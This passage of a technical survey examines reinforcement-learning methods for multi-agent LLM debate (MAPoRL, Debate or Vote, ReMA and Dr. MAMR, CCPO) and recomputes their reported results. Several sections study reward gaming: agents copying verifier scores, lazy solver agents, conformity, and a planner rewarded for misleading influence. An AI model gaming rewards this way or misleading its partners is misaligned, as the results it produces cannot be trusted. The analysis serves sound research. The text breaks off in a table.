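Park and colleagues ran five experiments with MAPoRL, mostly on Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters (the MAPoRL paper gives 3.4 billion). They used a compressed version of the model to save memory and tested it on 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 1,200 from ANLI. At those sizes, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is a little over one percentage point.

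### Trained against untrained debate

In the main experiment, two agents trained together in three-turn debates. Teams of three then debated the test questions, also for three turns. Training covered only the second and third turns, so both the trained and untrained teams gave their first answers with the same untrained model, and any difference between them had to come from how they revised those answers. The untrained agents could write up to 600 tokens per answer, twice the limit for the trained agents.

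Both teams began at 67.7% on GSM8K. The table shows how their answers changed in the next two turns, as a percentage of all questions.

| | Untrained, turn 2 | Untrained, turn 3 | Trained, turn 2 | Trained, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 58.6 | 59.0 | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| Wrong to right | 10.2 | 4.9 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Right to wrong | 9.1 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Stayed wrong | 22.1 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 16.6 |
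| **Accuracy after the turn** | **68.8** | **64.0** | **79.7** | **80.9** |

The final gap is 17 points, far more than chance would produce. Most of it comes from the trained team keeping more of its right answers. Over the two revisions, the untrained team lost 19.0 points by replacing right answers with wrong ones, while the trained team lost only 4.7. The trained team's corrections added 17.9 points, not much more than the untrained team's 15.1.

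On ANLI, the untrained team went from 48.2% to 46.8% and the trained team from 48.2% to 53.2%. Unlike on GSM8K, this difference came mainly from corrections, which added 18.9 points for the trained team and 12.6 for the untrained team. Both teams lost about 14 points by abandoning right answers, and in the second turn the trained agents gave up more right answers than the untrained ones (8.6% of questions against 7.2%). MAPoRL therefore improved the agents' ability to correct wrong answers on ANLI, whereas on GSM8K it mainly made them harder to mislead.

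The untrained team is also a weak baseline on GSM8K, because its third turn lowered its accuracy. If it had stopped after two turns, the gap would have been 12 points. None of the five experiments includes a majority vote among nine untrained answers, which would use as many responses as a three-agent, three-turn debate. In the 2023 experiment by Huang, Chen and colleagues, such a vote beat prompted debate by five points.

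### Better at solving, or better at revising?

Training on thousands of math problems might simply make a model better at math. To check this, Park and colleagues gave the trained models the questions without any earlier answers to read.

| | Untrained model | Trained for turn 2 | Trained for turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.9% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| ANLI | 45.1% | 45.8% | 45.3% |

None of these differences is larger than one would expect by chance, which is the paper's best evidence that the agents learned something about using a debate. In ACC-Collab, by contrast, the trained actor was already more accurate on BoolQ before its critic had written anything.

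But a debate also lets an agent reread its previous answer and try the question again. A model that had learned only to check its own work would score 61% without a debate and improve in one, just as these agents did. One could test for this by having a trained agent revise its answer with no partners, or with partners' answers to a different question, but none of the five experiments did either.

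The agents also kept some of their skill on a benchmark they had not trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GSM8K | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| ANLI | GSM8K | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Nothing | ANLI | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K | ANLI | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

Park and colleagues take this as a sign of a general ability to collaborate. It at least suggests that the agents learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But the last column overstates the effect, because the untrained team's score drops again in its third turn. The transferred agents beat the untrained team's best turn by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on ANLI, and the ANLI gain could easily be due to chance. Agents trained on the benchmark itself beat the same baseline by 12.1 and 4.6 points, respectively.

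### The agents could see the verifier's scores

A simpler explanation for much of the improvement is that agents can copy the answer with the higher score. MAPoRL's prompts show them the verifier's score for every earlier answer, so an agent that reads "8" with a score of 0.84 and "12" with a score of 0.12 can choose "8" without following anyone's reasoning.

The test without earlier answers can't rule this out, because it removes the scores along with the answers. An agent that had learned only to copy the top-scored answer would do no better than before on a question shown without them. Transfer to other benchmarks doesn't rule it out either, since copying the top-scored answer works on any benchmark with a good verifier.

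It is unclear from the description of the experiments whether the untrained agents also saw the verifier's scores. If they did, the comparison is fair, and training taught the agents to use information they had been wasting. If they didn't, only the trained team had help from the verifier, which is right about 91% of the time, and part of the team's lead came from the verifier.

In either case, the obvious baseline is to have three agents each answer once, without debate or reinforcement learning, and pick the highest-scoring answer. None of the five experiments includes this baseline, but a rough estimate is possible.

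Suppose that every copy of Phi-3-mini gets the same 34% of GSM8K questions right and the same 12% wrong. Suppose also that on the other 54%, each copy is right half the time and wrong answers never match. A single copy is then right on 61% of questions and a vote among three on 68%, as in the experiment. If the verifier replaces the vote, approving 91% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones, and the team picks at random among the approved answers (or among all three if none is approved), the team gets 78% right. If the verifier correctly judges only 80% of the answers to the 54% of questions on which copies can differ, the team gets 73% right.

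The trained team reached 79.7% after its second turn and 80.9% after its third. So, on fairly crude assumptions, selection by score could account for between two-fifths and three-quarters of the 13-point improvement over the first turn. A different mix of easy and hard questions would change the estimate.

On ANLI, the same method gives an estimate of 56% to 61% for selection, so picking the top-scored first answer might have beaten the trained debate, which reached 53.2%. If the trained agents did see accurate scores, they didn't follow them consistently, which counts against the idea that score-copying is all they learned.

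Hiding the scores at test time would largely settle whether agents follow the reasoning or the scores. Swapping the scores between answers would be more informative, because an agent that follows the scores would switch answers, while one that follows the reasoning would mostly keep the right answer.

### The bonuses, recomputed

Park and colleagues tested the transition bonuses, which reward changes from wrong to right and penalise the reverse. In two-turn debates, they raised one bonus at a time from 0 to 2 and counted how often answers changed in each direction. None of the five experiments compares the influence-aware reward with the immediate or the cumulative one, so they don't measure what an agent learns from being rewarded for its partners' later answers.

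The natural measure is *net corrections*, the share of changes from wrong to right minus the share from right to wrong. The last column below shows this measure, recalculated from the individual entries in the preprint's tables.

| Bonus raised to 2 | Changes it applies to | Reported effect | Net corrections, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | Agent's answer, majority right | +9.5% | 17.57% → 19.24% |
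| $\alpha_0$ | Agent's answer, majority wrong | +2.57% | 6.81% → 6.78% |
| $\beta_1$ | Majority's answer, agent right | −1.32% | 1.51% → 1.61% |
| $\beta_0$ | Majority's answer, agent wrong | +17.2% | −2.27% → −1.99% |

**The $\alpha_1$ result holds.** Net corrections rose by 1.67 points, which is 9.5% of the starting value. The bonus was meant to encourage wrong agents to accept a correction from a correct majority, but such changes became slightly less common (22.9% to 21.9%). The improvement came from correct agents who agreed with a correct majority and abandoned their answers about half as often (5.3% to 2.7%). The penalty seems to have caused the improvement, and the reward for accepting corrections did little.

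The table lists the starting value as 0.0661, but it should be the difference between 0.1244 and 0.0563, which is 0.0681. With that correction, the $\alpha_0$ result changes from a 2.57% gain to a 0.4% loss. The $\alpha_1$ bonus, which doesn't apply when the majority is wrong, raised the same measure to 7.38%.

**The $\beta$ results depend on the labels.** The caption of the $\alpha$ table defines $\Delta_0$ as net corrections against a wrong majority and $\Delta_1$ as net corrections with a right one, but the column headings reverse these definitions. The discussion of $\alpha$ follows the caption, so it uses the correct numbers. The discussion of $\beta$ follows the headings, so it credits $\beta_0$ with a change in cases where the agent was right, even though that bonus doesn't apply to those cases.

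According to its caption, the $\beta$ table has the same columns as the $\alpha$ table. This can't be right, because both tables start with all bonuses at zero, yet one entry for that setting is 0.2286 in the first table and 0.0221 in the second. The recalculation above assumes that the $\beta$ table describes changes in the majority's answer, as the definition of the bonus implies. It also assumes that the entry 0.0686 has a misplaced decimal point, since only 0.00686 fits the total printed beside it.

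On this reading, the reported 17.2% gain for $\beta_0$ is a rise from 1.51% to 1.77% in the wrong category. In the right category, net corrections improved by 0.28 points, and $\beta_1$ went from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. None of these changes means much, because even with 4,000 answers, about what three agents would produce on the GSM8K test set, each figure would have a standard error of roughly 0.3 points.

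$\beta_0$ is the bonus that can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. With the bonus, the majority answer changed less often in both directions: it went from wrong to right in 3.5% of cases instead of 4.5%, and from right to wrong in 3.7% instead of 5.2%.

The two tables are also hard to reconcile. With all bonuses at zero, individual answers improve by a net 24 points in one table, while the majority answer gets worse by 0.8 in the other. The tables may come from different datasets, but the description of this experiment doesn't name them. Park and colleagues describe the gain as relatively modest in three-turn debates with all four bonuses set to 1 or 2.

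### Mixed pairs and imitation

In the fourth experiment, Phi-3-mini debates a different model, either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3-8B. Two base models had to fit in memory at once, so these debates had only two agents and two turns. Llama was the weakest of the three on its own, although it is more than twice the size of either of the others. Park and colleagues report that trained mixed pairs can do better than the individual models, especially when the two models have different strengths.

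With two agents, the scoring makes it easy to overrate a debate. A disagreement counts as a tie, so the team's score is the average of its members' scores. Suppose one agent is right 70% of the time and the other 50%. The team scores 60% on the first turn. If the weaker agent then copies the stronger one every time, the team rises to 70% without solving any question the stronger agent missed. To show that two different models combined their strengths, the pair has to score higher than its better member, not just higher than it did on the first turn.

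In the last experiment, the agents learned from examples of good debates instead of from rewards. Park and colleagues had untrained models produce 12,800 debates on GSM8K-style questions. They removed debates with badly formatted answers or a wrong final vote, then kept the 1,280 with the highest verifier scores. They trained the model to reproduce these debates, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*.

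Accuracy fell to 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third, about 11 points below untrained debate in both. Changing the randomness of the model's output didn't help.

The choice of examples may be one reason. Debates that end with a right answer and a high score are often about easy questions, which the agents answered correctly from the start. A model that imitates them mostly practices repeating an answer, with little practice at deciding whether to change it. It also never sees a bad revision marked as bad. However, this would explain a lack of progress better than a loss of 11 points, and the small number of examples may also have hurt performance.

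The result doesn't show that only reinforcement learning can teach collaboration. ACC-Collab trained on pairs of better and worse responses, without reinforcement learning, and improved in 14 of 15 cases. Park and colleagues also mention two studies from 2025 in which repeated fine-tuning worked once the researchers added better examples.

### What happened when others used the method

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to replicating MAPoRL, which it retrained as a baseline for its own method, but it changed much of the setup. It used Qwen2.5-3B, replaced the trained verifier with a rule-based check and PPO with a different algorithm, and trained on only 2,000 questions from math, coding and science. It then tested the agents alone and in a standard debate, with at most 500 questions per benchmark.

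| Benchmark | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | Debate, untrained | Debate, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.0% | 84.8% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 68.9% | 69.5% | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| MBPP (coding) | 54.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |
| SciBench (college science) | 32.7% | 34.1% | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.8% | 28.1% | 28.4% | 31.5% |
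| MMLU | 61.4% | 61.4% | 62.8% | 64.8% |

The average gain from training is 1.4 points in debate and 1.1 points alone, so the large difference seen in the original experiment has almost disappeared. In that experiment, training helped a debating team a great deal but did not help an agent working alone, which was the main evidence for learned collaboration.

This doesn't refute the original result. Qwen2.5-3B already solved 84% of GSM8K questions, so it had far less room to improve than Phi-3-mini. Researchers also have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. But one difference fits the simpler explanation of MAPoRL's success. Xue and colleagues tested the agents in a standard debate, which has no verifier, so the agents had no scores to follow.

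Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, a software framework for training several agents, adopt what they describe as MAPoRL's reward shaping. Their version is quite different. It leaves out the partners' later answers and compares an agent's current result $R$ with the average $Q$ of its own earlier results. It has two modes, with a weight $\alpha$ that is unrelated to MAPoRL's bonuses:

$$\text{margin: } R + \alpha\,(R - Q), \qquad \text{quality: } R + \alpha\,\big(QR - (1-Q)(1-R)\big)$$

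The bracket in the second formula simplifies to $R + Q - 1$. Since $Q$ is fixed when the agent writes its current answer, a right answer earns exactly $1 + \alpha$ more than a wrong one in both modes, whatever the agent did before. The shaping therefore can't change which answer is best. It can give revisions more weight than first answers, which have no history. In the margin mode, subtracting $Q$ can also reduce noise, as COMA's baseline does.

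The measured effect was still large. Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-3B agents in two-turn debates, and the agents averaged 45.6% across three math benchmarks with the reward shaping and 36.6% without it. Part of that gap comes from AIME, where the scores of 16.7% and 6.6% correspond to five and two problems out of 30. The 4.1-point gap on MATH-500 is based on many more questions. These results support the general idea that the form of the reward matters in debate training, but they aren't evidence for rewarding influence.

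*MARTI* also includes the comparison with voting that the original experiments lack. With Llama-3.2-3B, the averages over the same three benchmarks were as follows.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 16.0% | 28.7% |
| Majority vote among four answers | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Debate, two agents and two turns | 19.5% | 32.1% |

Voting was slightly better than debate with the same number of answers before training, but debate was better by a small margin of 2.1 points afterward. The comparison is fair because the trained vote used a model trained to answer alone, and both methods used four answers. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning to solve the problems rather than from debate.

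*Stronger-MAS* (2025) lists MAPoRL's accuracy on GSM8K as 81.0%, apparently taken from the original paper, and compares it with that of a pair of agents, one that reasons in words and one that writes and runs code. With the same Phi-3-mini model, this pair reached 84.4% without training and 88.7% with it. Running code prevents most arithmetic mistakes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two training methods. It does show that giving one agent a tool helped more on this benchmark than MAPoRL's training did.

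*Stronger-MAS* also tests whether agents have to learn together. MAPoRL supports this claim with its two-action game, but none of its five experiments trains one agent by reinforcement learning alongside a frozen partner. In *Stronger-MAS*, two agents built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find a path across a ten-by-ten grid, one by using tools and the other by checking the output and choosing the moves. Agents trained separately and then paired solved 16% of the grids, while agents trained together solved 96%. When the agents trained together swapped jobs, they solved 6%.

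That is a much clearer sign of learned teamwork than anything in the GSM8K results, but it comes from a task with two distinct jobs. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, joint training of a larger 8-billion-parameter model raised the pair's score from 56.5% to 56.6%. In a debate, where every agent does the same job and could have answered alone, the agents have less to learn from each other.

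## Late 2025: doubts about debate, and agents that stop contributing

Most of the 2025 training experiments compared trained debaters with untrained ones, which shows what training adds but not whether debate itself is worthwhile. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested that directly, using models that had not been trained to debate.

### Five answers against thirty

Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and a majority vote was taken either on their first answers or after further turns of debate. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school math (GSM8K), two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), everyday reasoning, and judging which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. The table gives average accuracy.

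| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after three turns of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after six turns of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that voting beat debate when both used the same number of answers. Here, voting won with a third as many answers as the three-turn debate and a sixth as many as the six-turn debate.

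With Qwen, voting's average lead over three-turn debate comes entirely from arithmetic (99% against 76%) and GSM8K (94.0% against 88.7%). On the other five benchmarks, debate was 1.3 points ahead on average, which could easily be chance with 126 to 300 questions in each. With Llama, voting was better on five of the seven.

Voting does so well on arithmetic because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A single Qwen answer was right 81% of the time. If no two wrong answers match, two right answers out of five are enough to win the vote, and five such answers include at least two right ones more than 99% of the time.

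Some of debate's earlier advantage may also have come from how researchers extracted answers. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' 2023 experiments, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. The older method had missed many correct answers, and it missed more when the agents hadn't debated.

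Larger models gave similar results. Three GPT-4 agents did about equally well with and without debate on four benchmarks. When the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, they answered only five more of the 272 medical questions correctly with debate than without it.

### Why the average belief doesn't move

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each turn, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it has read, including its own.

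Suppose three such agents answer and read each other.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 60%. Some debates strengthen the right belief and others weaken it, but the expected belief after the turn is the same as before. A quantity with this property at every step is called a *martingale*. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

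The general proof takes one line. If an agent has $S$ balls, a share $p$ of them for the right answer, and it reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, its expected new belief is

$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p$$

The result holds for an agent only if the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. If the agents differ, the result can still hold for their pooled belief, with the weaker agents' expected gains offsetting the stronger agents' expected losses.

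A debate can make the majority vote slightly less accurate. In the example, the majority of the three agents is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.2% after it. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all three have now taken in the same evidence, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. *When Debate Helps* (2026) therefore treats the martingale as a baseline that real debates can depart from. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites the result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under other assumptions.

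The measurements only partly fit the model. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat over five rounds. For Qwen, average accuracy changed by about a point or less on four benchmarks, but it fell by 4.6 points on arithmetic, 4.5 on GSM8K and 8.9 on formal logic.

The series may also leave out the largest change. Its first value for arithmetic is 54.0%, but the same language model averaged 81.4% when answering alone, and five agents that are right 54% of the time would be very unlikely to reach 99% by voting. So the series probably starts after the first exchange, which would have lowered accuracy by about 27 points. Agents that merely counted answers wouldn't lose so much. Some of the loss could come from formatting rather than bad reasoning, but either way debate did harm that the theoretical model doesn't predict.

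### Right answers given up

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied how agents change their answers. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two more turns. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonSenseQA and in seven on MMLU, but raised it in six on GSM8K. Many of these changes are within the margin of error, but the largest, a drop from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU for one Llama and two Mistral agents, is not.

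Overall, agents changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence, but an agent that only counted answers would do the same, since two opposing answers outnumber one. The net loss of right answers is better evidence of a fault, because counting alone would leave the average accuracy of identical agents unchanged.

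They also told the agents that each right answer would earn a payoff and that their goal was to maximise it. The agents still abandoned right answers about as often, and in many cases more often.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness when two different models looked for errors in another model's work. If one debater was much stronger, the pair's result was close to the average of their individual results, because the stronger one gave up correct judgments to reach agreement. But when the prompts asked debaters to supply missing evidence for a judge instead of seeking consensus, debate beat single models that used the same number of tokens. Part of the case against untrained debate therefore applies only to debate that seeks consensus.

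### What a training reward would have to change

The models' weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, so any payoff mentioned in a prompt was only more input text. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to update the weights, which changes how a model responds to its partners.

In the urn model, an agent's expected belief rises only if it gives right answers more weight than wrong ones. Suppose the agent reads its partners' reasoning well enough to add two balls for each right answer and one for each wrong answer. Its expected belief then rises from 60% to about 66% in one turn. If it instead adds half a ball for every answer, it becomes more stubborn, and its expected belief stays at 60%. Being more open to all answers doesn't help either.

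*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for this kind of judgment to the model and proves that belief then drifts towards the right answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the drift comes from agents reporting their confidence, as long as they are more confident when they are right.

A suitable reward therefore depends on whether a revised answer is correct, and the training debates have to include disagreements. MAPoRL's immediate reward already meets the first requirement. On GSM8K, its untrained agents lost somewhat more correct answers than they gained, fairly close to the balance that a martingale implies. Its trained agents gained far more than they lost. However, the trained agents could see the verifier's scores, which can create an upward drift just as well-calibrated confidence can, even if no agent follows its partners' reasoning. A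 bonus for reaching agreement would not create that drift, and it would reward the conformity that Wynn and colleagues observed.

### A solver that stops solving

Rewarding right answers doesn't ensure that every agent contributes. In the clearest case, *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a planner that decides what to do next and a solver that carries out the steps. The two take turns until the planner ends the exchange. The agents have different jobs, so this isn't strictly a debate, but both receive the same reward for the final answer. In the multi-turn version, they are also the same model with different prompts.

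In November 2025, *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* described such a pair working out how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The planner did the whole calculation itself and got 2,520, because it noticed that L appears twice but missed that E does too. The solver wrote nothing until the planner ended the exchange, then gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 1,260, and the solver would have found the second E if it had counted the letters.

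To measure laziness, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the words of one agent's step and compared the probabilities for the next output with and without that step. If the probabilities barely change, the step contributed little. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the solver's influence fell almost to zero and the planner's grew.

Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three questions out of 500. That is too small to show that training did harm, but training brought no visible benefit on this benchmark. Instructions not to give empty or trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

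### Does averaging over turns cause laziness?

The proposed cause is a detail of the training formula. ReMA's multi-turn version of GRPO divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns $T$ in the exchange, to keep long exchanges from dominating. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise produce, the actual update is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{T} Z_t$$

Suppose two exchanges begin the same way and both end with the right answer, one after two turns and the other after six. The first gets half of its original update and the second gets a sixth. The proof shows that, in general, the shorter exchange has the larger update unless the longer one's $Z_t$ is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths, which is three in this example. The researchers also found that exchanges with empty or copied replies had fewer turns in the first 20 training steps. They conclude that training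 favours short exchanges and therefore lazy ones.

The argument works for successes but not for failures. When both exchanges fail, the formula penalizes the shorter one more. For example, with an advantage of $-1$, a two-turn exchange gets $-1/2$ and a six-turn exchange gets $-1/6$. According to the paper, the shorter exchange receives the smaller penalty.

This matters because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. Suppose a group has four attempts at one question, two short and two long, and one of each length succeeds. Each success has an advantage of $+1$ and each failure $-1$. After the division, the updates are $+1/2$ and $-1/2$ for the short exchanges and $+1/6$ and $-1/6$ for the long ones. The updates cancel at each length, so they favour neither. The theorem compares two exchanges with the same result, so it doesn't prove that training as a whole drifts towards short ones.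 Better evidence comes from removing the division and measuring the effect.

### Rewards for influence and for starting over

The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division by $T$ and adds two rewards.

One is for influence. For each step, the method compares the probability of the next output with the step visible and with it hidden. If the next output has a probability of 0.20 with the step and 0.05 without it, the difference in logarithms is $\ln 0.20 - \ln 0.05 \approx 1.39$. (The printed formula subtracts in the other order, which would penalise helpful steps, so it is presumably a misprint.)

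A single comparison may depend on the exact wording or on how one exchange happened to continue, so the method averages the influence of all steps with nearly the same meaning across the sampled exchanges. The idea comes from the *Shapley value* in game theory, which averages a player's marginal contribution over all possible groups of other players. Calculating the Shapley value directly would take many extra samples, whereas this average uses exchanges that training has already produced.

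The other reward is for useful restarts. When agents are more active, their conversations get longer, and a solver can get stuck on its own early mistakes. Dr. MAMR lets the solver discard its previous work by writing a marker, then start again from the planner's instructions. To judge a restart, the method hides the solver's earlier outputs and measures how the probability of the final answer changes.

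| | Final answer becomes more likely | Final answer becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is right | +1 | −1 |
| Final answer is wrong | −1 | +1 |

Untrained models rarely restart, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted a few misleading steps followed by a restart. During reinforcement learning, each step's advantage is then

$$A = A_{\text{result}} + 0.1\,C + 0.1\,R$$

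where $C$ is the influence, $R$ is the restart reward, and the method first puts all three terms on a similar scale.

The researchers also tried the more obvious solution of having a trained verifier score every turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward gaming. But their printed formula adds the verifier's score to the ratio between new and old probabilities, not to the reward. If they trained with the formula as printed, the formula itself could have destabilised training.

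### What each part contributed

The researchers removed one part at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version. The OlympiadBench and Gaokao 2023 results are more informative than those on AMC and AIME, where a single problem changes the score by 2.5 and 3.3 points respectively.

| | OlympiadBench | Gaokao 2023 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3% | 65.2% | 62.5% | 20.0% |
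| Without the restart reward | 50.6% | 63.9% | 57.5% | 16.7% |
| With the division by $T$ put back | 47.9% | 63.6% | 55.0% | 13.3% |
| Without the influence reward | 45.3% | 63.4% | 52.5% | 13.3% |
| ReMA | 42.6% | 57.9% | 50.0% | 13.3% |

Removing the influence reward lowers performance the most. Restoring the division also lowers the OlympiadBench score by 4.5 points, so the division does seem harmful, even though the proof doesn't fully explain why.

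Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were as follows.

| | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 30.6% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 42.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 45.7% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Pair trained with Dr. MAMR | 48.1% | 58.4% | 62.5% |

ReMA improved the pair on average, but a single trained agent did better at every size. A team that can't beat a single agent isn't worth the extra compute, so this is more serious than the small drop on MATH500. Dr. MAMR beats the single agent by 2.4 to 4.4 points, but much of that lead comes from AMC and AIME, which have few problems. The single agent's 75.5% on MATH500 would be 377.5 questions out of 500, so its scores, unlike the others, may be averages over several runs. Dr. MAMR and the single agent also differ in the fine-tuning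 on restarts.

Dr. MAMR also trained more stably. In training with 7-billion-parameter models, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not. The solver's influence rose steadily under Dr. MAMR, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork because the method's reward includes influence.

### Does rewarding influence also reward misleading?

The influence term doesn't depend on correctness. If the planner confidently gives a wrong formula and the solver follows it, hiding the formula changes the solver's next output a lot, so the planner still earns the reward. The social influence reward of 2018 has the same flaw. A planner can also gain influence by dictating a whole calculation for the solver to copy, which is close to the laziness the reward was meant to prevent.

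The main safeguard is the small weight of 0.1 on influence. If half of the exchanges succeed, the result contributes $+1$ or $-1$, so a wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one. A misleading step whose influence is three standard deviations above average gains only 0.3. The planner also shares the final reward, so the solver's failure lowers the planner's reward too.

This protection disappears when all attempts at a question fail. The result term is then zero for every exchange, and unless training skips such questions, it makes the most influential steps more likely even though they led to wrong answers. The planner is also most likely to be wrong on these questions.

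The other parts of the method help less. Averaging over similar steps reduces the reward for a lucky phrasing, but not for a wrong idea that persuades the solver every time. The restart reward depends on the right answer, but a restart erases only the solver's own work, so a misleading instruction from the planner remains. Qiao and colleagues reward an agent for influence only to the extent that its partners' next answers become more accurate, so a persuasive mistake receives no reward.

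## 2026: paying agents for what they add, and training them with bad partners

The natural fix for Dr. MAMR's influence reward is to base it on the difference an agent makes to whether the answer is right. Several methods published in 2026 try to do this, but they have to compete with the much simpler shared reward.

### The case for one shared reward

Qiao and colleagues describe MAGRPO, from *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as a centralised method with a team reward. Sharing a reward is simpler because the designer doesn't have to choose influence weights or transition bonuses, which also removes a possible source of error. As long as the score is accurate, an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's, which MAPoRL's $\beta_0$ bonus doesn't ensure.

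The drawback, as in the 1999 bar experiment, is noise from the other agents' actions. Suppose an agent writes equally good revisions in two debates. In one, its partner's first answer was a full solution and the team succeeds 90% of the time. In the other, the partner wrote nonsense and the team succeeds 30% of the time. If GRPO puts both revisions in one group, the first looks much better than the second. *Stronger-MAS*, first released as *Stronger Together*, reduces this problem by grouping answers by agent and turn, so that each answer is compared only with other answers to the same history. This grouping adds no new incentive, and it requires extra samples at every turn.

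A shared reward also gives credit to an agent that contributed nothing to a success. Under GRPO, if the team succeeds equally often whatever the agent writes, the agent's advantages average out to zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages its laziness. Any push towards laziness has to come from something else, such as a penalty on effort or ReMA's division by the number of turns.

### Taking one agent out

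Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, measure what an agent adds by removing it. Their method, CCPO, uses two agents with different jobs. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each question, the Solver also makes separate attempts without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's raw reward is

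$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the Thinker earns $+1$ when the pair succeeds and the lone Solver fails, $-1$ when the pair fails and the lone Solver succeeds, and 0 when both succeed or both fail. CCPO then rescales these differences using running averages, compresses them into the range from $-1$ to 1, and compares them within the group as GRPO does.

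Removing the Solver would leave no final answer, so the Solver needs a different reward. It gets a weighted average of the joint and solo results, after rescaling. The weight on the joint result is

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu/\sigma}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of $\Delta$. A Thinker that makes no difference on average gives $g = 0.5$. If it raises accuracy by 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, $g$ is 0.62. The weights therefore move only moderately towards whichever way of working has done better.

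Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result does not change the average direction of the Thinker's training. The solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so it works like COMA's baseline. Subtracting it can reduce noise, provided it predicts the joint result better than a constant zero would.

But GRPO doesn't compare rewards with zero. It already subtracts the group's average, and against that standard the solo result can make things worse. Suppose the pair succeeds 80% of the time on a question and the lone Solver 50%. The shared reward then has a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference $\Delta$ also contains the luck of a separate solo attempt, which raises its standard deviation to

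$$\sqrt{0.16 + 0.25} \approx 0.64$$

After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a joint success earns 2.5 more than a joint failure under the shared reward, but only about 1.6 more on average under the difference reward. The gap shrinks because the solo attempts add noise. Averaging those attempts first wouldn't help, because subtracting the same number from every reward in the group has no effect on GRPO's advantages. CCPO's rescaling changes the figures but doesn't remove this noise.

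Any benefit may therefore come from the Solver, if training also updates it on its solo attempts. Some of the results fit that explanation. In every case, Li and colleagues trained with GRPO on 7,500 competition problems and tested on MATH500.

| Model | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, Thinker removed for the test |
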